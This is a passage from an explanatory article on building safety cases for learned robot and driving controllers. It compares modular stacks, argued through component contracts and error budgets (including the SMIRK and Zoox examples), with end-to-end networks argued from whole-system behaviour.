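# Safety cases for modular and end-to-end learned robot controllers

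## What a safety case is, and the two ways to build a robot controller

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers in many industries write one before a machine goes into service, and an assessor or regulator then decides whether it is convincing.

Safety cases are harder to make for robots and self-driving vehicles now that neural networks partly or entirely control them. In some machines, a network finds the people and obstacles, and separate software decides how to move around them. In others, a single network turns camera images into motion. Both kinds of machine need an argument that they will not run into anybody, but the arguments have to differ somewhat, and engineers disagree about which deserves more trust. Most of the public evidence comes from automated driving, and the rest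 comes from industrial, mobile and humanoid robots.

### A small argument tree

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the argument that links them. Many engineers draw it as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. Claims branch downwards into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Context notes beside the claims define their terms, such as which press and which plant are meant. Assumptions, which are statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported, also appear beside the claims.

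The worked example in the SCSC text is a factory press. Here is part of it, simplified, with one invented objection added:

- Claim: the press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant.
  - Claim: the design deals with the hazard of hands caught under the plunger.
  - Claim: the design deals with the hazard of hands caught in the drive machinery.
    - Claim: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts.
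      - Evidence: an inspection report.
    - Claim: the press halts safely if somebody tampers with the cage.
      - Defeater: a maintenance log shows the press running with the cage open.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false. The German research institute fortiss, which publishes a machine-readable version of the notation, uses the word for any challenge to any element of the tree. If the maintenance log is genuine, the claim about tampering no longer holds, and the claim above it loses one of its two supports. The author can fix the press and gather new evidence. Otherwise, the author has to weaken the claim to what the evidence supports, then check which claims higher in the tree must also be weakened.

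Defeaters can also challenge the inference from one level of claims to the next. Each branching point depends on the inference that the lower claims, if true, are enough to make the upper one true. A reader may accept every lower claim and still reject that inference, for instance because nobody listed the hazard of a falling workpiece. SCSC warn that reviewers often criticize a sound test report when the real problem is how the author used it. A clear diagram doesn't make the inferences valid, but it lets other people see and challenge them.

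### By component, by hazard or by stage

The press argument splits its top claim by hazard. The same SCSC text also gives a simpler pattern, in which a system is safe because sub-systems A, B and C are safe. Splitting the claim by component suits organisations because each team or supplier can argue for its own part. The inference from safe parts to a safe system is weak, though, because parts that behave well separately may still cause harm together, so the author needs a further argument about how they interact.

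When a safety case is split by hazard, the author starts from each harm and identifies what prevents it, whichever parts are involved. The weak point is the list of hazards, because if the author misses one, no amount of evidence about the others will make the argument complete.

An author can also split by stage of development. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) derives seven stages from car-safety standards and from AMLAS, a York method for assuring machine-learning components. The stages are identifying hazards, setting safety requirements, managing data, building the model, verifying it, monitoring it in operation, and investigating incidents. The claims in such a tree are that the work was done properly, for example that the developers found the right hazards, the data covered them, and the tests were adequate. These claims are useful, but good process is indirect evidence of what the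 machine will do on a particular occasion.

Real safety cases mix the three. But a safety case can be divided by component only if the controller has components, and much of the disagreement about learned controllers starts from this constraint.

### Broken, or just not good enough

A machine can hurt somebody because a part has failed, or because its behavior is inadequate for the situation even though every part works. Car engineers treat these as separate problems.

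Functional safety, covered for cars by ISO 26262, is protection against harm from faults in hardware or software, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall that creates a hazard even though nothing is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these insufficiencies. The shortfall may be in the specification, if nobody worked out what the vehicle should do at a flooded junction, or in performance, if the vehicle misreads the junction. ISO's examples include a system that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that handles changes in sensor input badly. The standard specifically mentions machine learning as an area where such causes matter.

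The boundary between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be classed as a systematic fault, alongside software bugs. But ISO 26262 covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. A detector trained on too few pictures of wheelchairs shows no such departure, because it behaves as its training made it behave.

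Integrity levels grade how much rigour a safety function demands. Cars use ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers set the level from how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how well a driver could still control it. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* gives steering as an example of D and the radio as an example of A. Machinery has its own scales, PL and SIL. A high grade requires developers to take great care over faults, but it does not measure how well a camera system recognises a person in poor light.

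The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. In a safety case, the ODD is context that defines where the top claim applies, and a narrower ODD makes the argument easier. However, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a vehicle designed for motorways in clear daylight has to detect whether it is in those conditions. If a learned component does that from camera images, the boundary of the safety claim depends on the kind of component whose errors the claim was meant to contain.

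Learned components mostly cause trouble by being insufficient, because their behaviour comes from data. In ordinary software, somebody writes a requirement, somebody else writes code to meet it, and a mismatch is a bug. For a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the data serve as the specification, and no data set covers every combination of inputs. Training also tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, and a model can learn coincidental patterns in the data. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Even inside the ODD, new kinds of object appear that the training data did not include. Diagnostics would not report any of these problems as faults.

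Incompletely specified goals are a less tangible problem underlying the data. *The Safety of Autonomy*, another York paper, observes that people can pursue a partly stated goal, such as driving from York to London, and fill in the details sensibly as they go. Developers of an autonomous system leave those details to a machine, often without ever having written them down.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) develops part of a safety case for a road-sign detector. One requirement is that the detector correctly detect a stop sign on the vehicle's planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres. A detector that is working properly and meets this requirement may therefore still miss the sign in one frame out of twenty. The rest of the vehicle has to tolerate those misses, and it often can,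 because the camera captures many frames of each sign. Misses are not independent, however, since low sun that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. An author therefore needs evidence to justify multiplying the miss rates, which would give a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing the sign in a given three frames in a row.

Hawkins leaves hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer to a separate argument. Every learned controller needs that argument too, because its network runs on chips that can fail and inside software that can have bugs. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification for AI in cars that Hawkins applies, covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors.

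### From a chain of modules to one network

A modular stack is a controller made of separately specified components with defined interfaces between them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual one for a car. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) collect raw data. A localisation component works out where the vehicle is on a map. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their speeds, and prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. A planner then chooses a path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Several of these components may be neural networks, since "modular" refers to how the parts fit together, regardless of how much of the system's behaviour was learned from data.

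People design the interfaces between modules, and these interfaces can lose information. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a label and discards the rest of the scene. For example, "pedestrian, four metres ahead" omits that the pedestrian is walking backwards while waving to a friend.

An end-to-end policy is one network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor input into a planned path or motor commands. Training uses the error in the final output to adjust the entire network, so its internal representations develop because they improve the driving score. An early example, ALVINN (1989), used a single hidden layer of 29 units to turn a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser range image into a steering direction. Today's networks are vastly larger. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step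 recipe in which the network first imitates recorded human driving, then practises rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with a reward for safe outcomes. They consider version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, a turning point because one network handled everything from camera input to actuation, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code.

Many designs fall between the chain and the single network, and the label "end-to-end" now covers most of them. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a system as end-to-end if developers optimise it, as a learned policy or a differentiable system, for a final driving action or plan. That definition covers ALVINN's descendants, which map images directly to steering. It also covers UniAD, whose developers kept detection, tracking, mapping, prediction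 and planning as recognisable parts but organised them all around the quality of the final plan.

"Trained end to end" and "has no readable intermediate outputs" are different properties, though people often talk as if one implied the other. End-to-end training sets the parameters of all the parts together, using a score on the final result. Intermediate outputs are readable if an engineer can find, somewhere between sensors and motion, information such as a list of pedestrians or a map of free ground. UniAD and ALVINN were both trained end to end, but only UniAD has readable intermediate outputs. Separately trained parts can also lack readable outputs between them, as when a team freezes a vision network that somebody else trained and trains a planner on its raw internal numbers.

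In a modular stack, the planner usually receives the object list and little else, so a pedestrian missing from the list cannot affect the path. In a jointly trained network, the part that plans may also use internal numbers that never appear in the readable output. That output could therefore show a pedestrian who has no effect on the plan, or omit one who does. To use the readable output in a safety argument, developers would have to demonstrate for each network how closely it matches the information the plan is based on.

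A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers use VLAs for both robot arms and cars. SimLingo, a research VLA for driving, also produces a written commentary on its driving. People can read this commentary, but it may not reflect how the model chooses its actions. Taking instructions also adds a hazard that older controllers did not have, because a passenger can tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it.

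A hybrid design is a controller trained end to end that also outputs readable intermediate results, with a separate system that checks its plans. Some companies call this compound AI. Kapse uses "hybrid" more loosely, for nearly any mixture of learned and modular parts.

Methods for writing safety cases about learned systems were first developed for single components. The University of York's *Closing the gaps* (2022) considered machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context and excluded end-to-end applications. By March 2026, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues) had presented a safety case for SimLingo, an end-to-end driving system. Much of the argument is divided by situation. The claims that the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones are split across nine operating scenarios, including crossing an intersection,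 changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The example shows that a recognisable safety case can be built around a single network. It gives no reason to trust such a network on a public road, because the top claim is limited to the CARLA driving simulator.

### A warehouse robot, built twice

The designs are easier to compare on a warehouse robot than on a car, because cars involve complications such as traffic law and human drivers. The example robot has wheels and an arm. It drives along aisles between racks, picks up plastic bins and carries them to a packing station. The hazard is that its body or arm strikes a person who steps into its path. The robot's ODD is one building with a flat, dry floor and normal lighting, where trained adults work on foot.

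Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.3 seconds from camera image to brakes, and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), which is 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres. Stopping takes 1.3 seconds, and a person walking towards the robot at the same speed covers almost 2 metres in that time, so the robot has to start reacting when they are more than 3 metres apart, and earlier if its arm is sticking out. If somebody steps out from between two racks half a metre ahead, the robot cannot stop in time, whatever its controller does, unless it has already slowed to about 0.85 metres per second. To avoid hitting people, the robot therefore has to notice them and also slow down where they might appear.

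The modular version has four components. A detector, a neural network, finds people in the camera and depth images and outputs each person's position in metres. A tracker links these positions from frame to frame, estimates how fast each person is moving, and briefly keeps a person on its list after a pillar hides them. A planner uses the list and a floor map to choose a path for the wheels and a motion for the arm. A speed controller turns the path and motion into motor and brake commands. Engineers can specify what each component must deliver in measurable units.

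The single-policy version has the same cameras, wheels, arm and brakes. One VLA takes the images, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "bring the blue bin to station four", and outputs wheel and joint commands many times a second. It learned first from recordings of people operating the robot by remote control, then from practice in simulation. Its developers may have added an output that marks people in the image, but even if they did, no engineer specified a point inside the VLA where "person, two metres ahead" has to appear before the brakes come on.

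For the modular robot, the top claim can be split into four component claims: the detector finds people at three metres and beyond, the tracker keeps track of them, the planner slows at blind gaps and keeps clear, and the speed controller brakes at the rate the planner uses. The safety case still needs an argument that these four claims together imply the top claim. For example, every component could meet its own time limit, but if those limits add up to half a second, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop instead of 1.2.

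For the single policy, the author instead splits the safety case by situation, such as people stepping out from a gap, crouching at a low shelf, or walking backwards with a trolley. Trials of the whole robot provide the evidence for each situation. The author can split the case by stage of development for either version.

Suppose an engineer discovers that the training data contain almost no kneeling people. In the modular robot's safety case, this defeater challenges the claim about the detector, and the next question is whether the other three components could compensate for a late detection. In the single policy's safety case, it challenges the claim about kneeling people, if the author wrote one. Otherwise, it challenges the top-level inference that the listed situations were enough.

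## The case for modular stacks: arguing safety component by component

When engineers find that the modular warehouse robot's training data included too few kneeling people, they know which safety claim the gap weakens and which team must address it. Supporters of modular stacks want the entire safety case to work that way. They start with a hazard, such as the robot hitting someone who steps out of an aisle, and turn it into a requirement that the whole robot stop before contact. They then divide that requirement among the detector, tracker, planner and speed controller. Each team collects evidence for its own module, and a final argument has to show that the modules also work together.

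Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that fixed interfaces let a company assure each module separately and later replace one without assuring the whole system again, provided the new version meets its specification. Modules also confine machine learning to part of the system. In the warehouse robot, only the detector has to be a neural network, so engineers can test the planner and the speed controller on millions of synthetic object lists without a camera. If the planner then drives too close to a person whose position it was given correctly, engineers don't need to collect more training images for the detector.

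### One detector, six stages

The learned module needs its own method. AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning components, has six stages that run alongside development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives each stage a template argument and a list of documents to support it.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the result, including the images. SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network uses the camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian, and if so the car brakes.

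The first stage defines what the detector is responsible for. The team identified two hazards: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or it brakes hard for something else. They covered both with one requirement, that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They limited the ODD to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. This stage produces a description of the system and its surroundings, plus the safety requirements that the detector inherits.

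In the second stage the team turned those requirements into numbers. Within 50 metres the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images. Within 80 metres it may raise false alarms at a rate of at most 0.1% per image, and must place each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss the pedestrian no more than once. The evidence is the record of a formal inspection, for which reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately and then met to compare their findings.

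The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The team simulated 4,928 scenes in which eight human figures walked or ran at set speeds and angles, using different figures for training, internal testing and final verification. A child and a road worker appeared only in the verification set. The documents from this stage are the data sets, a log of how the team generated them, and the results of automatic checks on things like distances and image colours.

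The fourth stage, training, produces a log of design decisions and internal test results. In the fifth, engineers from a partner company who had not helped build the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The detector missed only 0.18% of the images within 50 metres, but its false-alarm rate was 0.21%, twice the limit. SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. Turning it on cut false alarms to 0.015% and raised misses within 50 metres to 3.2%, so the two networks together met both limits.

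The sixth stage puts the component into the complete system. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian starts 20 metres away and runs towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which leaves about a second. The detector met its requirements, but preventing that collision depends on how fast the car approaches, so evidence about the detector cannot show that the car will avoid it.

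The team published enough for an outsider to look for defeaters. One concerns the limit on runs of misses, which originally allowed two or more misses in 1% of five-frame sequences. The team checked the results against 3% instead, and the detector with its anomaly filter scored 2.3%, which would have failed the original limit. Another is that a single miss rate for "pedestrians" hides which pedestrians the system missed. Across all distances, the anomaly filter added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were images of the road worker, probably because work clothing looked unlike anything in the training images.

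### Contracts between modules

An assume-guarantee contract states how one module depends on another. It consists of an assumption about the module's input or surroundings and a guarantee about its output that holds whenever the assumption does. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example inspired by Alice, the California Institute of Technology's entry in a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles. The perception module's contract assumes that visibility is not poor. It guarantees that, for each of three positions at a junction, the module reports a car exactly when one is there. In thick fog the assumption fails, so the module can report cars incorrectly without violating the contract.

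Contracts can be combined if the guarantee of one module implies the assumption of the next. For the warehouse robot, the detector's contract might guarantee that, if the aisle is lit to the normal level and the lens is clean, every person who comes within 4.5 metres appears on the object list within 0.4 seconds. The planner's contract might assume this and guarantee that the planned path always leaves room to stop. Together they give a guarantee about the path that depends only on the lighting and the lens. Those two assumptions need support from elsewhere in the safety case, for example from a light sensor that slows the robot in a dark aisle.

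It is hard to know what to guarantee about a learned detector. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a perception contract, which is a simplified description of the errors the detector might make. The description must be broad enough to cover the real detector's behaviour, at least in some stated part of its environment, and narrow enough that the rest of the system stays safe under any error it allows. For example, if the contract is that every reported distance is within 30 centimetres of the truth, the planner can add 30 centimetres to its safety margin, and engineers can then prove that the robot stops in time. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated aircraft landing.

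Under this method, a person detector is accurate enough if the planner can tolerate its errors. However, the proof is only as good as the bound on those errors. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) notes that perception contracts assume such a bound, and concludes that contracts are not a complete or straightforward way to specify vision systems. The survey *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) found that published safety guarantees state assumptions about perception less often than one would expect. Many analyses seem to take accurate sensing for granted, so even a rigorous proof about the planner rests on an unexamined premise.

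A learned detector rarely justifies the same guarantee in every situation. *CUBICS* (2026) instead assigns a degree of belief to the guarantee for each situation in the ODD, so a detector might have a strong guarantee in an open aisle and a weak one at a cluttered packing station. The degree of belief in the upstream module's guarantee can then serve as evidence for the downstream module's assumption. So far, the method has results only for single components, and chains of components are left to future work. The modular case depends on combining component evidence into a system claim, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still considers an open scientific problem. That paper calls for, among other things, a better theory of how uncertainty passes across interfaces.

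### An error budget for the warehouse robot

Suppose one person an hour enters the robot's path and the target is at most one strike per million hours. The robot may then fail in at most one of every million encounters, or ten in ten million. The engineers might allot four of those ten failures to the detector, two to the tracker, two to the planner, and one to the speed controller and brakes together, and reserve the last for interactions between modules that nobody listed.

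Adding up the shares this way is safe even if the modules tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one module fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the detector's share depends on multiplying chances, which can understate the risk when failures tend to occur together.

If a person comes into view 4.5 metres ahead and walks towards the robot, the gap closes at 3 metres per second. The robot has to start reacting when 3.15 metres remain (1.2 for its own stopping distance and 1.95 for the distance the person walks in the meantime), which leaves 0.45 seconds to detect the person. At ten frames a second, the detector can miss the person in the first four frames and still report them in time, but if it also misses the fifth, the report comes too late.

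Suppose the detector misses 1 frame in 100 on average. If the misses are independent, it misses five in a row with probability 0.01⁵, or once in 10 billion encounters, which is 4,000 times better than its allowance of four in ten million. But the misses may share a cause, such as low sun through a loading door. In the worst case, a detector that misses the first frame misses all five, so the probability is 1 in 100, which is 25,000 times worse than the allowance. The average miss rate is therefore not enough to show whether the detector meets its allowance.

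What matters is how often a first miss turns into a run:

P(five misses) = P(first miss) × P(four more misses, given the first)

If the first factor is 0.01, the second can be at most 0.00004, so no more than one in 25,000 first misses can continue for another four frames.

SMIRK gives some idea of how far real misses depart from independence. Without the anomaly filter, the detector missed about 0.14% of images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, two or more would fall in the same five-frame window about 0.002% of the time. Borg and colleagues found two or more in 0.13% of windows, roughly 70 times as often, even in simulated daylight with clean sensors. The anomaly filter makes runs of misses more likely still, because once it has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating that object as an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection leads to an unbroken run of misses.

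A supporter of modular stacks can answer that contracts are meant to handle this. Once engineers know about the loading door, they can add "no low sun in the lens" to the detector's assumptions and have the robot slow down whenever a cheap sensor detects glare. This addresses the shared causes that someone has identified. For the others, the contract should limit the length of runs of misses as well as the average miss rate. Otherwise, a retrained detector with half as many misses could pass as an improvement even though the remaining misses come in longer runs.

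### Zoox adds up the risk

Zoox, an Amazon-owned company whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, published its safety case framework in August 2026. CleanTechnica reprinted the company's text as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*. Zoox's driving software has the five functions of the usual modular stack, from localisation to control. A separate collision checker with its own perception can override the planned path.

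Zoox estimates risk in three areas: how the software drives, how the vehicle copes with faults, and how people run the fleet, including the chance that remote staff give bad guidance. It combines the three to predict the number of miles per collision, per injury and per death. "We add all the risk up," Qi Hommes, the vice president responsible, told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). The risks are added as events per mile, so the largest one has the most effect on the total. For example, using invented figures, if the software caused one collision per million miles and the other two areas each caused one per ten million, the total would be 1.2 per million miles, or one collision about every 830,000 miles.

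Zoox compares its estimate with a human benchmark, which it builds from published US crash and mileage data and adjusts for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use. The target is to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. Zoox updates the safety case before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operating procedures, and makes the change only if the combined estimate meets the target. Zoox acknowledges that very rare situations have little effect on such an estimate, so it keeps a separate set of simulated near-collisions in which the robotaxi has to do at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

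Zoox argues the safety of its hardware largely component by component. Engineers give each safety goal an ASIL, derive requirements for sensors, computers and actuators, and inject faults to see whether the vehicle reaches a safe state. Although the driving software is also modular, Zoox estimates its risk by running all of it together, in simulations that search for the conditions most likely to produce a collision, in replays of recorded drives, and on closed courses. The published framework has no separate risk figure for perception or prediction, and Zoox contrasts its approach with component-level analysis of individual failures. Testing the software as a whole avoids having to multiply miss rates, but modularity then saves less work than promised, because even a change to one module requires reassessing the combined risk.

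Outsiders can check Zoox's method but not its result. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that Zoox does not say how much safer counts as "significantly" safer, or what figure its fleet currently reaches. It also notes that the company had recalled all 105 of its robotaxis three weeks earlier. Axios adds that the framework is Zoox's own, and no independent body has certified it.

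### What the interfaces leave out

Critics of modular stacks argue that the interfaces between modules can cause harm. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which the perception module outputs much the same free space ahead: a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and a street outside a school that has just let out, with a bus waiting on one side and parked cars on the other. The output is correct in both scenes, but a planner that receives only a map of free space lacks the information it would need to slow down for children who may run out between the cars.

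Separating prediction from planning can distort behaviour in a subtler way, even when neither module is faulty. If the prediction module forecasts how others will respond to the vehicle's own plan, it tends to predict that they will give way, and the planner becomes too aggressive. If it ignores the plan, the planner treats everyone else's path as fixed and becomes too cautious. The obvious remedy is to send more information across the interface, such as warnings about places where people may be hidden, or to let the two modules exchange proposals. But designers have to think of each addition, and two-way exchange makes the contracts harder to write.

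Small errors can also grow as they pass down the chain. Suppose the warehouse detector places people to within 5 centimetres, and the tracker calculates their speed from two frames a tenth of a second apart. If the first position is 5 centimetres too near and the second 5 centimetres too far, the speed is wrong by a metre per second. A person approaching at 1.5 metres per second appears to be approaching at 0.5, and a forecast two seconds ahead is out by 2 metres. The tracker can average over more frames, but it then takes longer to detect that a person has sped up.

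Good design can prevent some of this growth. SMIRK gets an object's speed directly from the radar, so its detector can tolerate position errors of up to 50 centimetres. Each module can also pass on an error range as well as its best estimate, and the planner can act on the worst plausible case. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren) builds its argument on this idea. Perception reports its confidence and current capabilities, and the vehicle drives more cautiously when these are poor. The error ranges then have to be statistically reliable, which the paper lists among the unsolved problems.

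### Nobody can finish the sentence "detect pedestrians"

AMLAS starts from requirements, and it is doubtful that anyone can write a complete set for a task like detecting pedestrians. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so a person lying in the road falls outside them. Another requirement is that the detector perform as required in every situation the car may encounter within the ODD, which restates the goal.

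Even the precise requirements only approximate the hazard. The team counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the network's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. A box around most of a distant child could therefore count as a false alarm, although braking for that child would have been right. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise metrics for such requirements, how to justify on safety grounds the properties chosen for the data, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid once the system is in use.

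Perception contracts are one solution, because they replace "detect pedestrians" with an error bound that the planner can tolerate. Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose listing losses instead of trying to list every hazard, and giving each loss a frequency that society could accept. For the warehouse robot, the losses might be a strike by the body, a strike by the arm, a bin dropped on somebody's foot, and any other injury. The last entry makes the list complete, and no entry depends on how the robot works inside.

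This proposal solves the problem of the list, but it is hard to estimate how often "any other injury" will happen when nobody can say what it would be. It also weakens the case for modular stacks in particular, because a limit on strikes per million hours applies to the whole robot, and an engineer can hold a single network to it just as well. Supporters of modules can fairly respond that the single network has the same incomplete requirement hidden in its training data, and that a reviewer can at least read a written requirement and notice that it leaves out people lying down.

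### When the modules depend on each other

The circularity objection is more serious, because it grows stronger as the modules improve. In a simple stack, information flows one way. Ullrich and colleagues describe newer designs in which it also flows back. An analysis of the situation, itself built on perception, directs perception to what matters, and prediction and planning influence each other. Each value that crosses an interface may then be permissible while the loop as a whole produces bad behaviour. At that point, they argue, assuring modules separately reaches its limits.

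To save computing power, the warehouse planner might tell the detector which aisles to examine closely. The detector then guarantees only that it finds everyone in those aisles. The planner guarantees that it selects every aisle where someone might be, assuming that the detector has reported everyone so far. Suppose the planner leaves out an aisle with a man in it because the detector has reported nobody there, and the detector has reported nobody because the planner has not selected that aisle. If the man walks out and the robot hits him, both modules will still have met their guarantees.

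Logicians usually repair a circular argument like this by spreading it out in time. At start-up the detector scans everything, so its first report doesn't depend on the planner. After that, each guarantee relies only on what the other module delivered one step earlier, so the argument is no longer circular. This works when the guarantees are absolute, but a learned detector offers only probabilities, and the small chances of failure add up. If each step has a chance ε of breaking the chain, engineers can prove this way only that the chance of a break within *n* steps is at most *n*ε. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so a target of one in a million per hour requires an ε of about 1 in 36 billion.

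Engineers can also break the loop, for instance by making the detector examine the full view every 0.4 seconds regardless of the planner's output. The detector's guarantee then no longer depends on the planner, but the full scans use some of the computing power that the exchange was meant to save. Engineers have no similarly easy way to break the two-way link between prediction and planning, because its benefit comes from the exchange itself. Merging everything into one network would not remove the mutual dependence either, and Ullrich and colleagues expect the safety concerns to be worse there, since engineers would lose the interfaces where they can now check each part.

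## The case for end-to-end policies: arguing safety from whole-system behaviour

Tesla and Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, have given up the interfaces between modules and each train one large network to drive. They expect better driving, and they accept that engineers can no longer check a perception module or a planner by itself. They therefore have to argue safety from how the whole vehicle behaves.

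### What a programmer would have to write down

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained why the company stopped building modular systems in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025). Tesla used to build them because they were easier to debug. It stopped partly because human judgement on the road is hard to write as rules. For example, braking late for an obstacle is uncomfortable and braking early is slow, and the right moment depends on the speed and the situation.

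One of Elluswamy's examples is a large puddle covering the car's lane on a two-way road. Going round it means entering the oncoming lane, which a hand-written planner would normally penalise heavily. The programmer would have to weigh that penalty against the one for driving through the water, and decide how far ahead the road must be visibly clear before the penalty for entering the oncoming lane shrinks. Most drivers make this decision at a glance, and a network can learn it from recordings of them. In a post on X reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems".

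Tesla's second reason is that the interface between perception and planning is ill defined and loses information. In another example, one Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road, while a second backs up and drives round some geese standing still. A detector could report every bird's position and speed correctly without indicating which birds are about to cross. Designers could add a field for intent, but they would have to do the same for every other animal and object.

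In the example most relevant to safety, a car spins on a motorway, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla began braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car reached the barrier. The other car was then still moving out of the Tesla's path, so a planner given only that car's position and velocity would have had little reason to slow down. One video chosen by Tesla cannot show how often the network responds correctly to a skid, and a separate prediction module could also learn to recognise one if it received the images.

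Joint training is meant to preserve this kind of information. A detector trained separately may lose as many points for missing a pedestrian behind a fence as for missing one at the kerb. When the training score depends on the driving, only the second miss lowers it much, so the network learns to keep the details that affect what the car should do.

Elluswamy also argues that a single network takes a predictable time to run. This matters for stopping distance, because at full speed the warehouse robot travels another 15 centimetres for every extra tenth of a second of delay. But Elluswamy adds that the network can reason for longer in difficult situations, and the delay is then no longer constant. A safety case would have to use the longest delay that can occur while somebody is in the way.

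Wayve puts more weight on generalisation, the ability to cope with situations that were not in the training data. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that every drive includes something new. His example from the day of the interview was a road worker rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing without stepping into the road. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, says in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in such cases, whereas human drivers become more cautious.

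Wayve and Tesla both offer real demonstrations of generalisation, but neither company gives a failure rate for them. Wayve gave journalists rides in Tokyo four months after it first drove there. Elluswamy says in a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), that Tesla's first release in China had used no Chinese training data.

A network can also generalise wrongly. The blogger qwagrox suggests in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* that a network might learn to steer round dark, shiny patches, and then swerve to avoid a sheet of black plastic. Elluswamy acknowledges the problem. Tesla estimates that its network has to reduce about two billion units of input to two outputs, steering and acceleration, and in doing so it could learn to brake because tree branches are shaking. Tesla relies on its fleet to supply enough varied examples to rule out such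 coincidences. Kendall says that more data will not be enough, and that Wayve also has to design for safety.

### A behavioural safety case

Kendall wants a design that learns end to end and is still "functionally safe", and for which Wayve "can build a robust behavioral safety case". Functional safety is a separate demand from the behavioral case. It deals with faults, and an end-to-end car can meet much of it with ordinary engineering. Each Tesla, for example, has two computers with redundant power supplies and sensor connections. Both computers run a copy of the network, so if one fails, the other can drive.

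The second computer does not protect against functional insufficiency, since both copies can misread a scene in the same way. Elluswamy also says that when both computers are working, the car uses them together to drive more capably. The safety case therefore has to show that one computer alone drives well enough to take over, perhaps halfway through a difficult junction.

A behavioural safety case makes claims about what the vehicle does in stated situations, regardless of how it works inside. Its requirements cover things an observer could measure from outside, such as how much room the car leaves when it passes a pedestrian. Yu and colleagues derived the claims for SimLingo, the simulated driver that takes instructions, from hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard car-industry procedure. They listed five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.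 They worked out what would happen if each one failed in each driving situation, and graded the risk much as engineers do when they set an ASIL.

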